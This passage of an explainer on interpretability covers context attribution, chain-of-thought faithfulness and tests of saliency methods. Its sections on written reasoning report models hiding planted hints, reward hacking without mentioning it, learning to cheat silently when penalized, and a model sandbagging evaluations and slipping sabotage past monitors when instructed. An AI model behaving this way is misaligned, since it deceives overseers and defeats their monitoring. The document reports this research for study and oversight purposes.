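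Most methods make the task manageable by treating the finished answer as fixed and working with larger units of text. They score whole sentences of the prompt and explain whole statements in the answer.

### ContextCite

A user who gives a model several documents and a question may want to know which passages led to a particular claim in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* citations, which identify sources that caused the model to make a claim, from ordinary *corroborative* citations, which identify sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, there may be no source that supports the claim, but a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

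ContextCite works as follows:

1. The program splits the supplied documents, called the context, into sentences. It keeps the model's answer as it is.
2. It makes shortened copies of the context, choosing at random which sentences to keep. Every combination is equally likely, so a copy contains about half of the sentences on average.
3. It runs the model on each copy and computes the probability p of the *same* answer. This is the product of the token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has p = 0.36. The model doesn't have to write anything new, because one pass over the existing answer gives all the probabilities.
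4. It converts p into log-odds, y = log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which a linear model would not respect.
5. It fits a linear model by minimizing

Σ (y − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the copies, vᵢ is 1 if a copy contains sentence i and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weights wᵢ are the attributions. The second term, the lasso penalty, pushes most of them to zero.

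To explain one statement in a longer answer, the program uses only the probability of that statement's tokens, given everything the model wrote before them.

Suppose the context has three sentences:

- A: "The museum is closed on Mondays."
- B: "Its café serves lunch."
- C: "Cleaners work in the galleries every Monday."

Asked whether one can visit on a Monday, the model answers, "No, it is closed." The program then finds these probabilities for the same answer, whether or not it keeps sentence B:

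| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 95% | 3 |
| A only | 73% | 1 |
| C only | 27% | −1 |
| neither | 5% | −3 |

The linear model −3 + 4A + 0B + 2C fits all of these exactly, so the attributions are 4, 0 and 2. (The penalty would make the 4 and the 2 slightly smaller in practice.)

Three sentences have only eight combinations, so a program could try them all. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the program used 32 copies. Ordinary regression would have no unique solution with 99 unknowns and 32 equations, but the lasso can still find a good one if few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

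The procedure closely resembles LIME, except that it uses sentences instead of columns and weights every copy equally. Its results are easy to check by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They also tested whether the attributions predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi, so it is unreliable here too.

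Attributions like these can help a model check its own answers. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its answers were correct when it saw only the top-ranked sentences than when it saw the whole context. ContextCite can also expose *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. The injected text received the highest score in more than 95% of the tested attacks.

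A low score is harder to interpret. If the model learned the museum's opening hours during training, removing sentence A may barely lower the probability of the answer, even if the model relied on the sentence when it was there. Deleting a sentence can also make the remaining ones unclear. For example, "She won the prize in 1911" is of little use without the sentence that named Marie Curie.

### Sentences that matter together

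Suppose sentences A and C both say that the museum is closed on Mondays, so that either one is enough. The log-odds are then 3 if at least one of them is present and −3 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both sentences 0, because removing one changes nothing. ContextCite does better, since some of its copies lack both, and an unpenalized fit gives each a weight of 3. But it also predicts log-odds of 4.5 with both sentences and 1.5 with one, when the true value is 3 in both cases. The missing part is the joint effect,

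3 − 3 − 3 + (−3) = −6

which is the quantity that Qin and colleagues measured for "green" and "hand". Measuring joint effects exactly means testing every combination, which is practical only for short texts.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to about 1,000 words or sentences. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few of these affect the output. It uses techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a limited number of measurements, to choose which inputs to mask. It then works out which groups could have produced the observed changes. On long texts, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately, but it can require tens of thousands of runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite.

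*ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX from largely the same team, needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model. It uses the fact that when three words matter jointly, some of the pairs among them usually matter too. It masks random parts of the text, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, and extracts the important groups of words from the trees. In effect, it turns the text into a table with one yes-or-no column per word and explains a model fitted to that table.

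### Long contexts

Even a method that runs the model once per sentence takes a lot of compute when the context is a book. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out with three shortcuts. It stores and reuses the activations for the text before the deleted passage, since the deletion doesn't change them. It scores paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. With 1,000 sentences in 100 paragraphs of equal length, scoring all the paragraphs and then the sentences in the top five takes 150 runs instead of 1,000. It can also replace the original model with a smaller one from the same family.

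Combining these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. However, two paragraphs that contain the same fact may both score too low to reach the second round, and the smaller model may rely on different sentences from the large one.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, moves most of the computation to a training stage. A large model has hundreds or thousands of *attention heads*, each with its own attention weights, and averaging them treats all heads as equally informative. The method instead removes passages from many training examples and learns how well each head's weights predict the effect on the output. It can then explain a new answer using only the attention weights and the learned coefficient for each head. It performed about as well as methods that run the model many times for every answer. This supports the use of attention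 better than the early heat maps did, because the coefficients come from measured effects on the output.

### Which step of the reasoning mattered

*Reasoning models* write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, and information from the prompt may reach the answer only through it, so a method that traces direct links between prompt and answer can miss most of the process.

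Deleting a sentence from a model's chain of thought and scoring the same answer again can understate the sentence's importance, because later sentences may repeat what it contributed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model rewrite the rest of the chain 100 times with the sentence and 100 times with a different one in its place, then compares the final answers. If 80% of the continuations are correct with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence made a large difference.

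In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The key sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led the model to detect the discrepancy. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt tended to matter more than those that carried out calculations.

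The method requires a lot of computation. A chain of 150 sentences needs about 15,000 continuations, each up to thousands of tokens long, even when the continuations for one sentence are reused as the comparison for the sentence before it. The method therefore suits research on a few interesting cases better than routine use.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks like the model's own explanation of its answer, and anyone can read it. Image classifiers and boosted-tree models produce nothing similar. However, the chain of thought may not be faithful, because training a model to write good text doesn't guarantee that the text describes the calculation behind the answer.

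Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model uses it as input for every later token, whereas an explanation requested afterward can't. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) altered the reasoning to test whether it does influence the answer. For example, if a model writes "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36 eggs", a researcher can change 36 to 38 and let the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, it depends on the written step. The researchers also tried cutting the reasoning short, and they paraphrased it to check whether the exact wording carried information beyond its meaning.

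The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and larger models relied on it less on most tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such experiments, concludes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

### Planting a hint

Altering the reasoning can show that it matters, but not that it is complete. Another kind of test adds a known influence to the prompt:

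1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor would choose C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

As with the planted tokens that Bastings and colleagues used for text classifiers, the researchers know part of the true explanation in advance.

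Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this type on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A, which biased the models towards A on the next question. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. The model's explanation was normally that this was part of football, but when the bias favoured "implausible", the explanation was that the phrase probably came from another sport. Only one of the 426 explanations that Turpin and colleagues read for biased answers mentioned the bias.

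Neither model was a reasoning model in the current sense. Anthropic researchers tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern that marked the correct options and an answer hidden in the file's metadata. They also corrected for answers that would have changed without the hint's influence. Suppose that, out of 100 four-option questions, the answer moves to the hinted option in 30 cases and to one of the other two options in 10. Those 10 moves average 5 per option, so about 5 of the 30 moves to the hinted option are probably chance too. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 10 out of 25, or 40%.

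On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer when it was unfaithful (2,064 tokens on average) than when it was faithful (1,439), so lack of space does not explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

The researchers also trained models in six settings where an unintended trick earned a high reward. The models learned to use the trick in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In those five settings, a developer who relied on the written reasoning to detect cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

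Other results were more favourable to reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's figure was 39%, but these rates depend on the choice of hints and on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model's internal drafts can be more faithful than the output a user sees.

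Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it with pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river X is longer than river Y and whether Y is longer than X. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test detects only contradictory answers, so it would miss a model that is consistently biased.

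### Reasoning that a task requires

If a hint gives away that the answer is C, the model can copy the letter without writing down any steps, so its written reasoning can omit the hint without affecting the answer. However, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to continue.

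*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (von Arx, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization METR, tests this argument against Anthropic's results. The researchers replaced the simple hints with ones a model had to decode, for example by working through a calculation. When this was too hard to do without writing out the steps, the model's reasoning almost always showed the decoding. This also explains why Anthropic's rates were lower on the harder questions, where copying the hint was no more difficult.

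METR's result is reassuring for people who monitor a model for complicated misbehaviour. An elaborate plan to break into a computer system should leave traces in the written reasoning, even if that reasoning isn't a complete account of the model's calculation. OpenAI had evidence of this in early 2025 from a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60% (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues, 2025). But in the same experiments, when the researchers penalized the model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

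The result is less useful to a rejected loan applicant or a patient. A bias about age or race is more like the simple hint, because it can change a decision without any written steps. Reasoning that mentions an influence is fairly good evidence that the influence was there, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

### Models that need to write less

METR's argument depends on which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that range has grown. Researchers measure it by making a model answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on 37 such benchmarks, in 31 of which the model has only one pass through its layers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. It clearly improved on tasks with several dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups,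 which would once have required written work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

To hide something in its written reasoning, a model also needs some control over what the reasoning contains. In a study from before Astra, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but all the models had less control when they reasoned for longer.

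Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect properties of the model's behaviour, such as harmful intent. Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so the decrease probably isn't explained entirely by Astra writing fewer steps.

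These findings come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to hide something, and they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text, which could let a model write out a long calculation without a monitor noticing. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI adds that Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. METR's argument therefore still holds for those tasks, but a task must now be harder to count as complex.

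The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces it to ordinary sources of progress. Base models that predict text better and models with certain changes to their architecture can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

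Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Some of these monitors also produce text, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. This text comes from a separate tool, and researchers have to test its faithfulness as well.

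## The same explanation methods tested on tables, text and images

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large model's prediction, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. Most tests remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, as it should if those inputs mattered. Others use models whose workings the researchers know in advance, compare several methods with one another, or check whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

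### Removing the inputs that rank highest

For images, the usual tests are *deletion* and *insertion* curves. A deletion test works as follows:

1. A program ranks the patches of a photograph by the heat map.
2. It replaces the top 5% of patches, reruns the network and records its confidence in the class.
3. It continues with the next 5% until nothing of the photograph is left.
4. It averages the recorded confidences, which gives the area under the curve.

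Suppose deleting patches in the order ranked by one heat map gives confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while using another map's ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The first map has the lower average, 0.34 compared with 0.58, so it better identified the patches that mattered. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher average is better in that test.

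The outcome depends heavily on what replaces a patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heat-map methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. With black patches, the average confidence was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random ranking, so Grad-CAM looked barely better than random. When the researchers made the transformer ignore the patches instead, the average was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random ranking. The black patches had pushed the confidence close to one third, the level of a blind guess among three classes, no matter which parts of the scan they covered.

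Researchers who work on text often use two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020. Both start from the probability p that the model gives to its original label:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the chosen words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(chosen words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near 0. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that "A dull and boring film" is negative, and an explanation picks out "boring". Without that word the classifier is still 93% sure, because "dull" remains, and with "boring" alone it is 94% sure. The comprehensiveness is only 0.02, which makes the word look unimportant, but the sufficiency of 0.01 shows that it is enough by itself. Using both measures therefore helps with duplicated evidence but not with strange inputs, since a one-word review is as unusual as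 a photograph full of black squares.

Different removal tests can also contradict each other. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 measures to 17 methods on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds. They grouped the measures by what each was meant to capture, such as faithfulness, and checked whether the measures in a group gave a method similar ranks. For occlusion and gradient × input on images, the ranks were clearly closer together than random ones in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who relies on one measure can easily choose a method that another measure would rank near the bottom.

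The measures of simplicity agreed much better, but apparently for a bad reason. They treat every pixel separately, so they gave Grad-CAM's compact blobs higher complexity scores than scattered single dots, though hardly any viewer would call the blobs more complex. The same measures make more sense for a table, where it doesn't matter which columns are adjacent.

### Retraining after removal

*Remove and retrain* (ROAR), a procedure from Sara Hooker and colleagues, avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network has seen blanked-out regions during training, a loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several well-known methods did little better on this test than random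 rankings.

But the heat maps explained the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a table lists each applicant's income in both euros and dollars, and a credit model uses only the euro column. A faithful explanation attributes the model's output entirely to that column. If the researchers then remove it and retrain, the new model can use the dollar column and be just as accurate, so the test would count a correct explanation as a failure.

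With images, the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the heat maps for snakes are long and thin, the retrained network can learn that a long, thin gap means "snake". A later test called ROAD skips the retraining and blends the gaps into the surrounding pixels.

Retraining is far more practical for tables, where training a new model may take seconds. Katakam used it to compare AGOP-IxG with other methods. Someone who has only the outputs of a bank's model cannot retrain it, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

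### Models with known answers

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did for text classifiers, know part of the correct explanation. With synthetic tables like Katakam's, they know the whole formula that generated the data, but the trained network may not follow it.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using small networks written by hand. In one, a yes-or-no column cancels the effect of a numerical one, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. In another, zero is a meaningful value, which reveals which methods automatically give it no credit.

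This approach works best for tables. For its image and text tests, *XAI-Units* specifies only which region or words should matter, not how much credit each should get. M4, a 2023 benchmark, applies the same faithfulness measures to image and text models. According to Lee and colleagues' comparison of such tools, it also has known answers for only part of its data.

Researchers can also find a feature's true importance by changing it and measuring how a trained network's output changes, provided the changed input still resembles the training data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses this approach on images and a table. The images were silhouettes of computer-drawn birds, and the true importance of the wings was how far the network's score fell when they were removed. The training images included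 birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird was not unusual to the network. The table had three columns, with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the true importance of a column was the change in output when its value fell by one step.

They then measured how much each method's attribution overlapped with the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Table |
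|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.56 |

All four methods did better on the table, but the comparison is uneven. The table has three columns, while each silhouette has 65,536 pixels, and the true attribution gives every pixel of a wing the same credit. A method that recognised the wing by its edge would score lower for leaving out the middle. A second measure reversed the ranking of the methods on the silhouettes. LIME best separated relevant pixels from random ones (0.93, where chance is 0.5), and the plain gradient scored exactly 0.5.

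The two kinds of data also had different definitions of importance. Removing a wing is a large change, whereas lowering a column by 0.01 is a tiny one, and the effect of a tiny change is what a gradient measures. The labels in the table depended on the sum

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2)

In a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first column contributes 0.5 to the sum and the second about 0.18, compared with a baseline of zero. But the first sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x₂ by one step changes the sum about 45 times as much as lowering x₁ by one step. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP had a baseline of zero and would favour the first column. That is correct for contributions relative to the baseline, but the test scored methods on the effect of a one-step change. The plain gradient's near-perfect score therefore doesn't make it the best method for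 tables in general.

### How often the methods agree

When researchers don't know the correct explanation, they can check whether several methods agree. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since the methods can be wrong in the same way. If they disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or they measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction contradict each other. Most of them looked at the top five to ten features, their order and whether each raised or lowered the output. They ignored the exact numbers because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

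The measures that the researchers built from these answers include *feature agreement* and *rank agreement*. For example, one method might rank income, age and savings highest, in that order, while another ranks income, savings and debt highest. They share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

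The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used a seven-column table of defendants, a twenty-column table of loan applicants, sentences from news articles, which an LSTM sorted by topic, and photographs, which a convolutional network labelled.

The methods disagreed more on the table with twenty columns than on the one with seven, and they disagreed most on the news sentences. On text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same position in both methods' lists.

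Some of this difference arises because random rankings agree less when there are more items to rank. The researchers compared the top 11 words of sentences that averaged about 44 words. Two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, compared with 0.14 for two random rankings of seven columns. A score of 0.1 is therefore well above chance for a news sentence but below chance for a defendant's seven-column record. Readers of the news explanations still get conflicting lists of top words, but the low scores don't prove that the methods are less faithful on text.

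The results for photographs seem to contradict each other:

- LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image.
- Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters. This is plausible because LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on image regions than on tables or text. A photograph has only a few such regions, each usually covering a whole object or the background.

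But the two results also come from different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things and disagreed strongly even on the table with seven columns. Other pairs of gradient methods disagreed on pixels too, so the choice of pair can't fully explain the difference. Separating the two causes would require running all six methods on the same regions.

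Most users have no good way to resolve such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Asking people to predict the model

If an explanation shows how a model works, it should help a person predict the model's output on new inputs. But it is easy to design a test of this that participants can pass without understanding the model. LIME's explanations include the predicted probability, so participants can read off the answer if they see the explanation of the case they have to predict. If the model is usually right, they can also do well by guessing the true label.

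Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid both problems. In the first, students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second, they predicted how an edit to the input would change the model's output, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so guessing the true label was no better than chance.

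The 32 students worked with short excerpts from film reviews and with the Adult table, from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the table. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the table (p = .014) but by only 0.99 points on the reviews. None of the other four types of explanation made a clear difference on either the reviews or the table alone, although one based on prototypes helped in the second test when the researchers pooled the results from both.

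These results are weak evidence that columns are easier to explain than words. The 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points on the table and from about −9 to 11 on the reviews, so the true effects could be the same. Hase and Bansal also tested five kinds of explanation on two kinds of data. If none of the ten combinations had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one reached p = .014 or lower.

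In one of the failures on text, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had picked out all three original words, but their weights were below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. These weights were too small to show that the change would reverse the label, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct. LIME also gave no weights for the replacement words, so a reader would have to judge them separately, whereas a new value in a table is at least another number in the same column.

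The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Their ratings did not predict whether they then answered correctly. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, a range that includes zero. A combination of all the explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help students answer correctly.

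Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the human participants with machine-learning models trained on the same information, and their results supported Hase and Bansal's findings. These models are useful for ruling methods out, because if a trained model can't extract anything from an explanation, a person probably can't either. However, an explanation that passes this test may still be too hard for people to read.

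Studies of heat maps often ask viewers for their opinions instead of asking them to predict the classifier's output. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image classifiers to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, and added a layer that smooths the network's activations. The heat maps became cleaner, and 65 participants rated them more trustworthy and more sufficient as explanations. On ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.6%. Viewers may therefore trust a network's maps more even though the network is wrong far more often. Their ratings measure how plausible the maps seem, and Hase and Bansal's results give little reason to expect that the same people would predict the classifier's output any better.

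### Documents that are both text and image

The studies so far used different models and tasks for tables, text and images, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference is due to the data. Models that take several kinds of input at once allow a closer comparison. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied models for scanned documents such as letters, forms and receipts. One of them, LayoutLMv3, uses the words, their order, their positions on the page and an image of the page, so a single attribution compares the importance of words with that of image patches.

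The researchers first had to choose a replacement for missing inputs. They tried several for each kind of input and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least, reasoning that any extra loss probably came from the replacement being unusual. For LayoutLMv3, they used a mask token for words and an average image for patches.

They then tested 13 methods with 17 measures. Occlusion did best overall, while the plain gradient and gradient × input ranked near the bottom. However, occlusion had an advantage because most of the faithfulness tests also removed inputs and replaced them with the same values that occlusion uses. One measure, of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as inputs are removed, was useless because even the slightest reversal gave a score of zero.

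The methods produced opposite results for how LayoutLMv3 sorts scanned pages into types such as letters and budgets. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of inputs in each explanation and counted how many came from the image. With attention weights, most of them did, up to 80%. Occlusion also favoured the image but gave the text a moderate role. Integrated Gradients attributed the model's decisions mainly to the text.

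Both accounts may be partly true. BERT, which receives only the words, was 89.7% accurate on this task, compared with 94.1% for LayoutLMv3, so the text alone contains most of the necessary information. The methods conflicted less when the model labeled single words on receipts and forms, where both Occlusion and Integrated Gradients gave the image little importance. But a company that wanted to know whether its model uses the wording of a letter or merely its layout would get a different answer from each method.

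### The same table as a picture and as text

A table can also reach a model in several forms. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, gave language models that accept images a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. The models saw the table as a picture, in Markdown, which lays out rows and columns with plain characters, or in JSON, which stores the values in nested lists. In a separate test, they had to answer the questions themselves. These are the averages for four models with about four billion parameters each:

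| Format | Questions answered correctly | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 49% | 34% | 61% | 44% |
| Markdown | 55% | 26% | 72% | 30% |
| JSON | 55% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The models answered questions slightly better when the table was text, but pointed to the evidence more accurately when the table was a picture. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that a picture preserves the alignment of rows and columns, while a model reading JSON has to reconstruct it from a long string. The results only partly support this, because the models found the right row more often in Markdown than in pictures. The sharp drop in accuracy at locating evidence in JSON also comes almost entirely from errors in identifying rows, which the models may have miscounted.

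These were small models, so larger ones may do much better. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the models were given the correct answer and had to find support for it. Their citations are therefore corroborative, in the sense that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for ContextCite. A model could cite the right cell even if its own answer had depended on a different one.

Models' confidence in their citations did not reliably indicate accuracy either. In JSON, their internal confidence in the cells they named averaged 57%, but they were correct about 1% of the time.

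### The impossibility theorem

Some failures come from the methods themselves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, first released in 2022, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change from the baseline output, and linear if its attributions can be summed across models.

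The theorem concerns what a person can conclude from such an attribution about how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a value slightly would raise the output. If the model can be any function from a sufficiently rich class, then in some cases no way of reading the attribution beats random guessing. Neural networks easily provide such a class.

An attribution for a column may not show whether raising that column's value would raise or lower the score. Suppose two credit models each score an applicant by adding up the values of one curve per column. In both, an income of €30,000 contributes 10 points and an income of €40,000 contributes 20. The first model's income curve rises steadily, while the second's peaks at €38,000 and is falling at €40,000. With a baseline of €30,000, an applicant who earns €40,000 gets an attribution of +10 for income from either model. Another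 €1,000 would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the applicant can't tell from the +10 which model the bank uses.

Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so methods will inevitably disagree. Their summary is broader than the theorem, which is about complete and linear methods and leaves several possibilities open.

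The theorem describes the worst case. If the model is known to be linear, a contribution of +10 from an above-average income does mean that more income raises the score. Many trained models are also smooth enough for an attribution to be a fair guide to their behavior near the input, so the theorem is compatible with LIME's success on the Adult table.

Methods that aren't complete can also avoid it. The plain gradient, for example, shows an applicant whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, but not how another €10,000 would change it.

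The most reliable option is to choose a precise question and run the model to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this can beat elaborate attribution methods. A bank can learn whether €1,000 more would help an applicant by changing one number and running the model again. As with counterfactuals, this is much harder for a review or a photograph.

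## Methods that read a network's internal activations

Attributions connect a model's output to its input and skip everything the network computes in between. Researchers can also record the activations in between, and change them to see what happens. The difficulty is that activations have no names. A table has a column called "income", but a layer of a network produces hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to find out what they stand for. Much of the early work on this used image networks, where a researcher can look at what a neuron responds to. (In a convolutional network, a neuron here means one filter together with its feature map.)

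### Drawing what a neuron responds to

*Feature visualization* produces an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. A gradient map computes a gradient of this kind once, for a class score, whereas here the program follows it for many steps.

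Without precautions, the image fills with fine noise that activates the neuron but never occurs in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes several remedies. A program can shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. It can also use a generative model to keep the image realistic, but then a viewer can't tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or the generative model.

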